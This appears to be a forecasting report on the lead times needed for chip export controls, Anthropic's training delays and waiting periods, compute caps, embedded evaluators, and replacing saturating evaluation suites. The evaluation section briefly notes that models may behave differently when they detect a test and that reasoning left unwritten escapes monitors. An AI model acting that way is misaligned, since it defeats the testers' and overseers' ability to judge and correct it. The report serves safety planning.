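Suppose AI reaches decisive capabilities by the end of 2028, meaning capabilities that give whoever has them first a lasting military or economic advantage. In the example with a complete stop, China would have acquired 65% of the chips it had at that point before the stop. Past controls and smuggling would therefore matter more than new domestic production. By the end of 2030, the old chips would make up 15% of the stock, and domestic production would matter most.

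This is why people with short timelines tend to support strict controls. Any chip sold in 2027 is useful to the buyer during the period they worry about, whereas the main drawback of refusing to sell it, a stronger Chinese chip industry, comes later. McGuire argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures support this claim about Huawei. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could be around 1% in 2028. Huawei's chips are also hard to use. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

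But on a short timeline, controls can't prevent a single dangerous training run. A site the size of Abilene could pass $10^{26}$ operations in about two days, and China has several times that site's computing power in total, though its chips are more scattered. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. In the next two years, controls can mainly limit how many experiments Chinese developers run and how many copies of a finished model they can run. The number of copies could be very important for AI systems that do research or carry out cyberattacks.

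If decisive capabilities arrive in the 2030s, critics of export controls have a better case. Controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and the developers' complaints and fixes help Huawei improve its software. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year, while H200 shipments stalled. The consultancy Futurum forecasts in *Escape Velocity* that Chinese AI chips will stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. Controls also invite retaliation. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need.

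Futurum's date looks too early for any chips that would compete with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold. American controls on chipmaking machines will also keep Chinese factories from using the most advanced processes until at least the end of the decade. Even Epoch AI's optimistic forecast of Huawei's output in 2030 is only 12% to 18% of the output it expects from Nvidia in 2028.

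The critics also have to show that selling China more chips would weaken its incentive to make its own. Beijing restricted imports of H20s when they were available, which suggests that it wants an independent industry whatever Washington does. American controls probably still add to that incentive by giving private companies the same goal as the government. But this effect seems too small and too slow to decide the question for anyone who expects decisive capabilities before 2029. For someone who expects them in 2035, the most important forecast is when China will be able to make advanced chips in large numbers, and a four-year horizon is too short to settle that.

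### Judging a control by the lag between models

People often judge export controls by how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones. The best open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) are Chinese, so people usually measure the lag of open-weight models instead. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gave a lag about twice as long on 16 October.

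Raschka's figure uses Artificial Analysis scores, which combine many kinds of tests, while Epoch AI's covers only cybersecurity. A developer can be close behind in general coding and further behind in finding and exploiting software flaws. The figures also depend on the date of measurement, because the lag grows daily until a new open model comes out, then drops suddenly. Neither figure includes the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the lag behind the real frontier is longer. An official worried about cyberattacks should use the longer figure.

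Neither lag is enough to tell whether the controls work. America has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, that gap would correspond to a lag of 15 to 17 months if nothing else differed. The actual lag is much shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, rent others abroad, or train their models on the answers of American ones. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also rents banned Nvidia servers in China, according to financing documents that the company disputes. If the documents are right, smuggling is part of the reason the lag is only three months.

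Forecasters should compare the effects of an export control with what would have happened without it. Computing power is a better measure for this than model scores, because forecasters can estimate how many chips China would have bought and check how many it has. They should count smuggled and rented chips too, or a control that merely shifts China to those sources will look like a success. Even a control that creates a six-month lead will not reduce risk if the companies ahead use that time only to build stronger models.

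### A question for export control officials

Suppose that in March 2027 the Commerce Department has to decide whether to spend more on catching smugglers or on controlling the machines and materials that China needs to make its own chips. It could ask:

*Will China have less than 6% of the world's installed AI computing power on (a) 31 December 2027, (b) 31 December 2028 and (c) 31 December 2030?*

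In the worked example, a complete stop brings the share below 6% on all three dates, and a stop that half of the chips evade never does. The resolution criteria could read as follows:

- **China.** This includes Hong Kong and Macau. A chip counts if it is physically there, whoever owns it. Chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere need a separate question.
- **Computing power.** The total covers all AI chips delivered since 1 January 2022, in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit arithmetic, or 16-bit for chips that don't support it. There is no deduction for chips that have gone out of use.
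- **Source.** Epoch AI's central estimates of chips by country decide, as published on 30 June of the following year. Later revisions don't change the answer.
- **Smuggled chips.** If those estimates leave out smuggled chips, the resolver adds Epoch AI's latest median estimate of them to China's total, and subtracts it from other countries' totals where they already include the same chips.
- **Missing data.** If Epoch AI has published no estimate for the date in question, three reviewers named before the question opens decide by majority from customs records, company reports and court documents.

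If (a) and (b) are unlikely, smuggling is probably the main problem, and more inspectors could help within a year. If (b) is likely and (c) is not, forecasters expect China's own factories to make up the loss, and the department should concentrate on machines and materials. It could also ask for the same probabilities with and without the H200 licences, although the difference might not be the effect of the licences, since a government may cancel them because smuggling is getting worse.

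## How far ahead must forecasts for training and release decisions look?

A company can postpone a training run or a release immediately, so a forecast that looks a few weeks to six months ahead is usually enough. Safeguards can take longer. If a company needs four months to protect a model against theft but only two months to train it, it has to start on the protection before training, when it can only estimate what the model will be able to do.

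### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, a company secures enough chips and chooses its data and methods using small test runs. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems by trial and error. Employees usually use the model before customers do.

Companies publish few dates for these stages. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model took less than two months in 2024. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Securing the chips takes longest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the time from starting a project to deploying the product will grow as companies use more computing power.

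Pretraining itself can't grow much longer. Epoch AI argued in 2022 that a run of more than 14 to 15 months would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and uses the technology available when it started. If that technology improves at a rate $g$, a run of length $T$ is worth

$$T \times e^{-gT}$$

which is largest at $T = 1/g$. If algorithms halve the necessary computing power every eight months, the best length is 11.5 months. If the largest site also doubles its capacity every seven months, the best length falls to 5.4 months. A company can upgrade some things during a run, so these aren't strict limits, but they show why faster progress makes runs shorter and decisions about them more frequent.

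Releases come more often than pretraining runs, because one pretrained model can be the basis for several products. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks up to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis.

The lengths below are rough estimates, and the stages overlap.

| Stage | Length | What a delay or safeguard can still change |
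|---|---|---|
| Securing chips | One to several years | The size of the run and the security of the building |
| Planning and test runs | One to six months | Data, methods and the starting date |
| Pretraining | Two to six months | Access to the unfinished model, and whether the run continues |
| Later training | Weeks to months | How the model behaves and what it refuses to do |
| Internal use and testing | Weeks to months | Which employees and AI agents may use the model, and for what |
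| Release | Days to months | Which customers get the model, and with what filters |

An unfinished model may be worth stealing some weeks into pretraining, so protection against theft has to be ready before anyone can test the finished model. Monitoring of AI agents has to be ready by their first internal use, while filters against misuse by customers can wait until release. If a safeguard takes four months to build and the company reviews its plans monthly, it must decide at each review whether the safeguard will be needed four to five months later.

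A release can also happen in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and two months later it launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. A company can still withdraw a model after release if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

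On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. This approach, called *pacing*, deliberately limits the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

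Anthropic wants to use the delay to protect the next model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if Amodei isn't satisfied with the progress by January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

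The essay also describes two delays to models that Anthropic had already trained, in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. It also restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

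Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security researchers can use the model during those two weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. For federal law, he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. His proposal would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

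### Why six weeks shrink to two or three days

In the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the project's simulation of AI companies whose systems help to develop their successors. In the simulation, progress depends on computing power, human researchers and the AI systems' own skill at research. The simulated company starts pretraining six weeks late but keeps improving its algorithms and data in the meantime, so the January run should produce a better model than a November run would have. It loses only six weeks of help from the new model, and it can still use the old one during that time.

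A simple calculation shows how small this loss can be. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction $s$, doing without it for 42 days delays later progress by

$$42 \times \frac{s}{1+s}$$

days. With a speed-up of 6%, this comes to 2.4 days. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same six weeks would be worth 14 days. The 6% is an invented figure chosen to match the estimate, and anyone who expects the next generation to be a large jump should expect a longer postponement.

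A waiting period delays every new model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

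It may seem odd that a two-month wait can cost more than two months. Suppose AI systems do the research, their speed is proportional to their capability, and capability would double every four months without a wait. If the company has to use systems that are $w$ months old, the growth rate falls from $k$ to the value of $r$ that solves

$$r = k e^{-rw}$$

An eightfold gain that would have taken 12 months takes about 15.7 months with a two-month wait, or 12.9 months with a 14-day wait. Each model arrives later, which also delays its use in building the next one. The results are close to Lifland's, partly because of the choice of a four-month doubling time.

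Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain, in which case the waits would total only 84 days, even if all capabilities research stopped during each one. Lifland is more welcoming but believes that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

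### What else a delay can achieve

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate. A six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, or not changing it at all if a rival builds it first.

The value of the delay therefore depends mainly on what Anthropic does with the time. If the company fixes a weakness that would have let someone steal the next model, the delay is worthwhile even if that model arrives on almost the same date. Trying out a waiting period also gives the company practice, which Lifland considers a benefit. Amodei hopes that competition for staff and customers will lead other companies to copy Anthropic's precautions. This could matter much more than two or three days, but it is the hardest benefit to verify.

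An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows that a safety measure can be valuable without delaying new capabilities. In the model, a company can take extra computing power for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but doing so early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic assumptions. These figures depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that rate.

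For the same reason, the end of a delay should depend on test results rather than a fixed date. Six weeks might be too long for one safeguard and too short for another. Before January, Anthropic could specify which security tests the new protections must pass, much as companies do in if-then commitments.

### How soon each form of pacing could start

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), policy writer Anton Leicht describes three approaches: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and speed limits on progress itself. Leicht would combine them in sequence, but thinks practical problems make most versions almost unworkable today.

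| Form | What has to exist first | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A rule on which models count, and a record of when training ended | At once in one company, but it has no effect until the next model is ready |
| Limit on computing power for research | Records of what the chips are doing, and someone to check them | Within months, with an immediate effect on research |
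| Safety standard | Tests of the safeguards, and someone entitled to judge them | At once for a company's own standard, later for a common one |
| Cap on capability growth | A measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate | Probably last |

The start dates are judgments about voluntary measures, and a law would take longer.

The AI Futures Project favours limits on computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Larsen and Dean propose shifting most of the research share to customers and safety work, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something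 more durable.

To show that it was keeping to a cap, a company would record every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the project's website, argues that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. But the proposal appeared on 17 November, only six weeks before its assumed start, so although a company could cut its research in January, outsiders would probably have to trust at first that it had.

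A fixed percentage also becomes looser as a company grows. If the company's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, 15% of the total after about 19 months would equal 64% of the starting total.

Researchers also disagree about how much a limit would slow progress in the meantime. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of METR's task time horizon, so a doubling time of four months would become eight. Barnett (2025) examined 36 algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He is more doubtful about what limits can achieve alone. If many improvements need only small experiments, a company under a limit can keep running those and drop the large ones.

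Waiting periods are easier to check than compute caps but slower to take effect. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two, since caps slow research immediately and waiting periods have more long-term benefits. The speed of a cap seems a strong advantage for someone who expects fully automated AI research in 2027.

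Amodei prefers blocking the training or deployment of models whose safeguards haven't kept up, because this would give companies a reason to improve them. Lifland thinks compute caps are more promising. A safety standard does encourage work on safeguards, but someone has to judge whether they are sufficient, and risk assessment is still too immature to settle many disputes about that.

Critics of pacing also worry that progress will suddenly catch up once the pacing ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if a restriction ends suddenly and progress can largely return to where it would have been. Both conditions could hold for a compute cap, because the company still owns the chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, lifting a 15% cap overnight would give researchers more than four times as much computing power. A company could reduce this risk by raising the cap gradually.

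### How companies predict their next model

Companies can forecast part of a training run's result from much smaller runs. They measure the *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and fit a curve such as

$$L(C) = c + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $a$ and $b$ describe how the rest shrinks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted results on a set of programming problems from runs with up to a thousandth.

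Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in $b$. Suppose $b$ is really 0.05 but the company estimates 0.055. If it extrapolates to a run 10,000 times as large, it will need 2.5 times as much compute as planned to reach the predicted loss. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, that is about seven months of growth. Companies can reduce the error with a few medium-sized runs, but these cost more and take longer than small ones.

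An accurate prediction of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. On one reasoning test cited by OpenAI, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Later training can also add abilities that the pretraining curve doesn't cover, and a small model may be too weak to show how a larger one will behave as an agent.

A forecast of research speed also depends on how well gains in small experiments carry over to large models, and whether they are useful outside the tests. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models both. In its model, AI that can outperform top experts arrives in February 2029 if AI improves slowly at judging real usefulness, and in June 2027 if it improves as fast at this as at other research skills. The 20-month difference comes from one assumption that small training runs can't settle.

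Outsiders can't make even the limited forecast that loss curves allow, because companies keep their small runs, training methods and starting dates secret. The public sees test scores only when a company releases a model, and never sees them for models used only inside the company. From outside, a cancelled run, a failed run and a delayed run can look the same. Officials planning for the next six months may therefore have older information than the company's staff.

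### What embedded evaluators change

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

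OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a report to be delayed, which could be a serious drawback when the decision is only weeks away.

Such evaluators can learn about a model before its release. They could also check whether a company observes a waiting period and compare the company's forecasts with its results. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The estimate would have been very hard to make from public test scores alone.

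The evaluators can't stop a training run, and they can examine only companies that give them access. But they make it possible to ask a forecasting question about confidential facts and publish only the answer.

### Should pretraining start in January?

Suppose a company has to decide on 11 January 2027 whether to begin pretraining a week later or wait another six weeks. It is building stronger protection for its model weights but doesn't know when it will finish. It could ask its staff and embedded evaluators:

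*If pretraining begins on 18 January 2027, will the company hold an inadequately protected copy of the new model that is better at cyberattacks than its best current model by (a) 1 March, (b) 15 April and (c) 11 July 2027?*

They could agree on these rules before anyone gives a probability:

- **Start.** Pretraining begins when the company first runs the job meant to produce the new model, not a small test run. If this happens more than three days before or after 18 January, the question is annulled.
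- **Better at cyberattacks.** The evaluators choose a fixed set of tests and record the best score of any model the company held on 11 January. They test a saved copy of the new model every two weeks, after brief extra training so that it can follow instructions. A higher average over three attempts counts.
- **Inadequately protected.** Protection counts as inadequate until an outside security team has spent two weeks trying to remove a dummy file, stored in the same way as the weights, and failed.
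- **Timing.** The company must hold a better copy while protection is inadequate, at any time up to the date in question. The date on which it saved the copy counts, even if the test comes later.
- **Evidence.** The evaluators decide from test results and company records, and publish only "yes", "no" or "annulled" within 14 days of each date. If they lose access, an auditor named on 11 January takes over.

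The company should ask the same question about a start on 1 March, with the same three dates. The probability for (c) might be 30% with a January start and 12% with a March start. If the loss from a theft is $D$, the chance that someone steals an inadequately protected copy is $q$, and six more weeks cost $C$, then waiting is worthwhile if

$$(0.30 - 0.12) \times q \times D > C$$

If (a) is close to zero for the January start, the company could also begin pretraining and pause the run on 1 March if the protection still isn't ready.

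## How early must work on a new evaluation suite begin?

Work on a new evaluation suite must begin while the old one will still be useful for at least as long as the new one takes to build. A suite stops being useful at *saturation*, when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. For tests of long software tasks, work on the next suite must now begin at about the time the last one is ready, or even earlier.

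### Building a suite

Builders start from a *threat model*, an account of how AI could cause a particular harm. For a cyberattack on a power company, the account might include finding a flaw in the company's software, writing a program to exploit it and staying unnoticed. They then write tasks that require these abilities but do no damage, such as breaking into a practice network on isolated computers. Each task needs instructions, working software and a way to score the result.

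The next step is to collect human baselines, which show how hard the tasks are for people. METR timed 563 human attempts, totaling more than 1,500 hours, for HCAST, one of the task collections it uses to measure its task time horizon. Longer tasks make this step much more expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to find the time.

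*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, estimates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. At $50 an hour, 3,200 hours would cost only $160,000, so the estimate apparently assumes much better-paid specialists or many failed attempts.

Finally, the builders validate the suite by checking that each task is solvable, that the scoring accepts every correct answer and that a model can't pass by cheating. These checks miss some mistakes. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Results are also harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

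Using a finished suite takes time too. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to find the software tools that suit it, then starts about 1,000 runs on the main set. The runs should take a day, but systems break and tasks need repairs, so testing one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's latest suite gives a rough idea of the total building time. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed to design longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues published results from the new suite nine months later, on 20 November. METR may have started before February, and it would have needed longer to measure all the human times, most of which are estimates according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Twelve months therefore seems a reasonable planning figure for a suite of long tasks with measured human times.

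### How long suites stay useful

A test can't show which of two models is better if both score 0% or both score 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that models now pass through the useful middle range very quickly.

| Suite | Early position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% in 2020 | 86% in 2023, 90% in 2025 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | Extremely hard for AI in early 2024 | Saturated about a year later |
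| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 13% in early 2025 | 45% by April 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% in November 2026 |
| METR's 228 software tasks | Expanded in January 2026 | Nearly saturated in February 2026 |

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a very hard test can become a moderately hard one. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected real paid projects in fields such as design and architecture and counted how often an AI agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

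Scores like these often follow an S-shaped curve, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success than the percentage. The odds grew 27-fold in just over a year, from about 0.026 to 0.7. At that rate, the best model would pass 90% around August 2027. Two measurements are weak evidence for a date, and the score could level off sooner because human judges disagree. But a team that needs 12 months to build a replacement should already have started if it wants one by then.

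METR's measure has no maximum score, so saturation shows up as uncertainty in the estimates. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the task time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

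This is a problem for release decisions, because a company needs tests that its model fails to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests of research ability that the company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague. They said no, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company's survey of its own staff.

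In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. So testers can still form a view after a suite is saturated, but they depend more on what the developer tells them.

Another suite, Think Fast, measures the length of problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. This matters for safety because monitors can read only the reasoning a model writes down. Using data up to April 2026, the suite's builders predicted a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the model nearly saturated the suite,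 scoring at least 98% on 10 of its 37 parts.

### The timing rule

Suppose a suite's hardest tasks take people $c$ hours, the best model has a 50% task time horizon of $h$ hours, and the horizon doubles every $d$ months. The months left until the model reaches the hardest tasks are

$$m = d \times \log_2 \frac{c}{h}$$

If the successor suite takes $B$ months to build, work on it should begin within $m - B$ months. If the current suite's longest tasks take 16 hours and a model's time horizon is 2 hours, $c/h$ is 8, so the horizon can double three times before it reaches the suite's limit.

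| Doubling time | Months left | Latest start if the successor takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 | In 9 months |
| 4 months | 12 | Now |
| 3.6 months | 11 | Five weeks ago |

Faisal reports the shortest of these doubling times for recent models. The choice between the other two would have mattered a great deal in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which METR later estimated to have a task time horizon of about 3 hours. A planner who expected a seven-month doubling time would have predicted that models would reach 16 hours in January 2027. With a four-month doubling time, the predicted date would have been late May 2026. METR declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable on 8 May 2026. The four-month figure comes partly from the same models, so this isn't an independent test of it, but the older trend would have badly misled the planner.

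The rule also overestimates the time left, because testers can measure a model's limit only with tasks it usually fails. METR's longest tasks took about 30 hours, but it stopped trusting results above 16 hours, almost one doubling earlier. Removing one doubling from the example leaves only eight months at a four-month doubling time, so work on the successor should have begun four months ago.

Even an error in the human timings as large as ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 cancels out if it affects every task, because it scales $c$ and $h$ equally. The error wouldn't cancel if only the longest tasks were mistimed, which is plausible because, as Cotra notes, their times are more often guesses. If the 16-hour tasks really took 7 hours, the suite would saturate almost five months sooner at a four-month doubling time.

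For suites of short tasks, the rule can be badly wrong. Going from 4 minutes to 32 minutes takes three doublings, but Fithian found that tasks in roughly this range are almost equally hard for AI, so a model might pass through all three at once. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so the rule is more reliable for long tasks.

### Tasks too long to time

A new suite must be difficult enough for the models that exist when it is ready, not for those that exist when work on it starts. The best models can now do tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours. If the next suite takes 12 months to build and should then last 12 months, it has to allow for six doublings at a four-month doubling time. Its longest tasks would need to take

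$$40 \times 2^6 = 2{,}560 \text{ hours}$$

This is 64 working weeks, so a person who began on the first day of the project would not finish before the suite was due. A single attempt would cost $128,000 at METR's minimum rate. Spending more to hire more people would not make one person's attempt at a year-long task much shorter.

Builders can avoid some of this by using work that people have already done. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index represent more than 6,000 hours of paid freelance work, and the freelancers' results serve as the human standard. In another benchmark, MirrorCode, AI agents recreate existing software, so the original program shows what the new one should do. In early results that METR published in April 2026, agents had recreated a 16,000-line program, a task that would take a person weeks.

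Unsolved problems, such as those in one part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, need no human timings. But each solution may end up in the training data of later models, so each problem is a fair test only once.

AI could also help to write the tests. In November, METR's staff rejected all the AI-designed evaluations, but the best, from Opus 5.5, came close to the required standard. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. If models soon reach it, suites could take much less time to build, though someone would have to check that an AI-written suite doesn't favour the model that wrote it.

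*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models. That seems plausible for suites of self-contained software tasks but less certain for tests of judgment, where progress is harder to predict.

### Bova's model of detection lag

Even a suite that still has some difficult tasks can reveal a dangerous ability too late. The *detection lag* is the delay between a model crossing a capability threshold and testers finding out. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how a limited testing budget affects this lag.

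In the first step of the simulation, Bova used METR's trend, in which the task time horizon doubles every seven months, to predict the best model's chance of success on tasks of every length at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. The success curve has the logistic shape that METR uses, with a fixed slope.

Bova measures a task's difficulty $x$ as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds it takes a person, so adding one to $x$ doubles the task's length. In METR's data, doubling a task's length roughly doubled the cost of running a model on it, so the cost of a run is about proportional to $2^x$.

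A full evaluation covers difficulties from $b$, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, to $u$, where it succeeds 10% of the time. With $r$ tasks for each unit of difficulty, its total cost is

$$C = \frac{r}{\ln 2}\left(2^u - 2^b\right)$$

Testers with a smaller budget $R$ drop the hardest tasks first. The new upper limit is

$$u_{\text{new}} = \log_2\left(\frac{R \ln 2}{r} + 2^b\right)$$

Each doubling in task length costs twice as much as the one before, so the last doubling uses about half of the money. Halving the budget therefore removes only about the last doubling, and cutting it to a tenth removes slightly more than three.

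The simulated model then attempts the remaining tasks, and testers estimate its ability with one of two methods. The logistic method is the one METR uses to find the task time horizon. The business-as-usual method adds up the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight.

Bova set the threshold at a task time horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds (shown as "220 seconds" in plain-text copies of the paper). This is about 291 hours, which is 12 days around the clock or more than seven ordinary working weeks. The equivalent weighted score is about 62.5. Bova ran the simulation many times to find how often the estimate reached the threshold, and took the median delay among the runs that eventually reached it.

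The logistic method detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing later and more often failed to detect it before the simulation ended. When testers drop the hardest tasks, they also remove the points available for them, so even a model that has crossed the threshold may be unable to reach 62.5.

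Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, found a similar danger in a more abstract model. When testers had hardly any tests for the most severe abilities, the chance of missing a threshold crossing altogether was about 10% in one scenario and 40% in another with less sensitive tests.

Bova's advice to use the logistic method is sensible, but the simulation favors that method because the simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve it assumes. METR uses the logistic method, and its estimates still became unreliable when it had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer. A better calculation can compensate for some missing tasks, but not when nearly all the hard ones are missing. The simulation also counts only the cost of running tests, not the time and money needed to build them.

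The seven-month doubling time now looks too slow. At that rate, models' horizons would grow from just under an hour in early 2025 to the threshold around the beginning of 2030. With a four-month doubling time, they would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to the threshold in about a year.

Faster progress would also use up testing budgets sooner. In Bova's model, the cost of a full evaluation grows in proportion to the task time horizon, so it rises 3.3-fold a year if the horizon doubles every seven months and 8-fold if it doubles every four. A fixed budget that just pays for a full evaluation today would cover 30% of the cost after a year in the slower case and 12.5% in the faster one.

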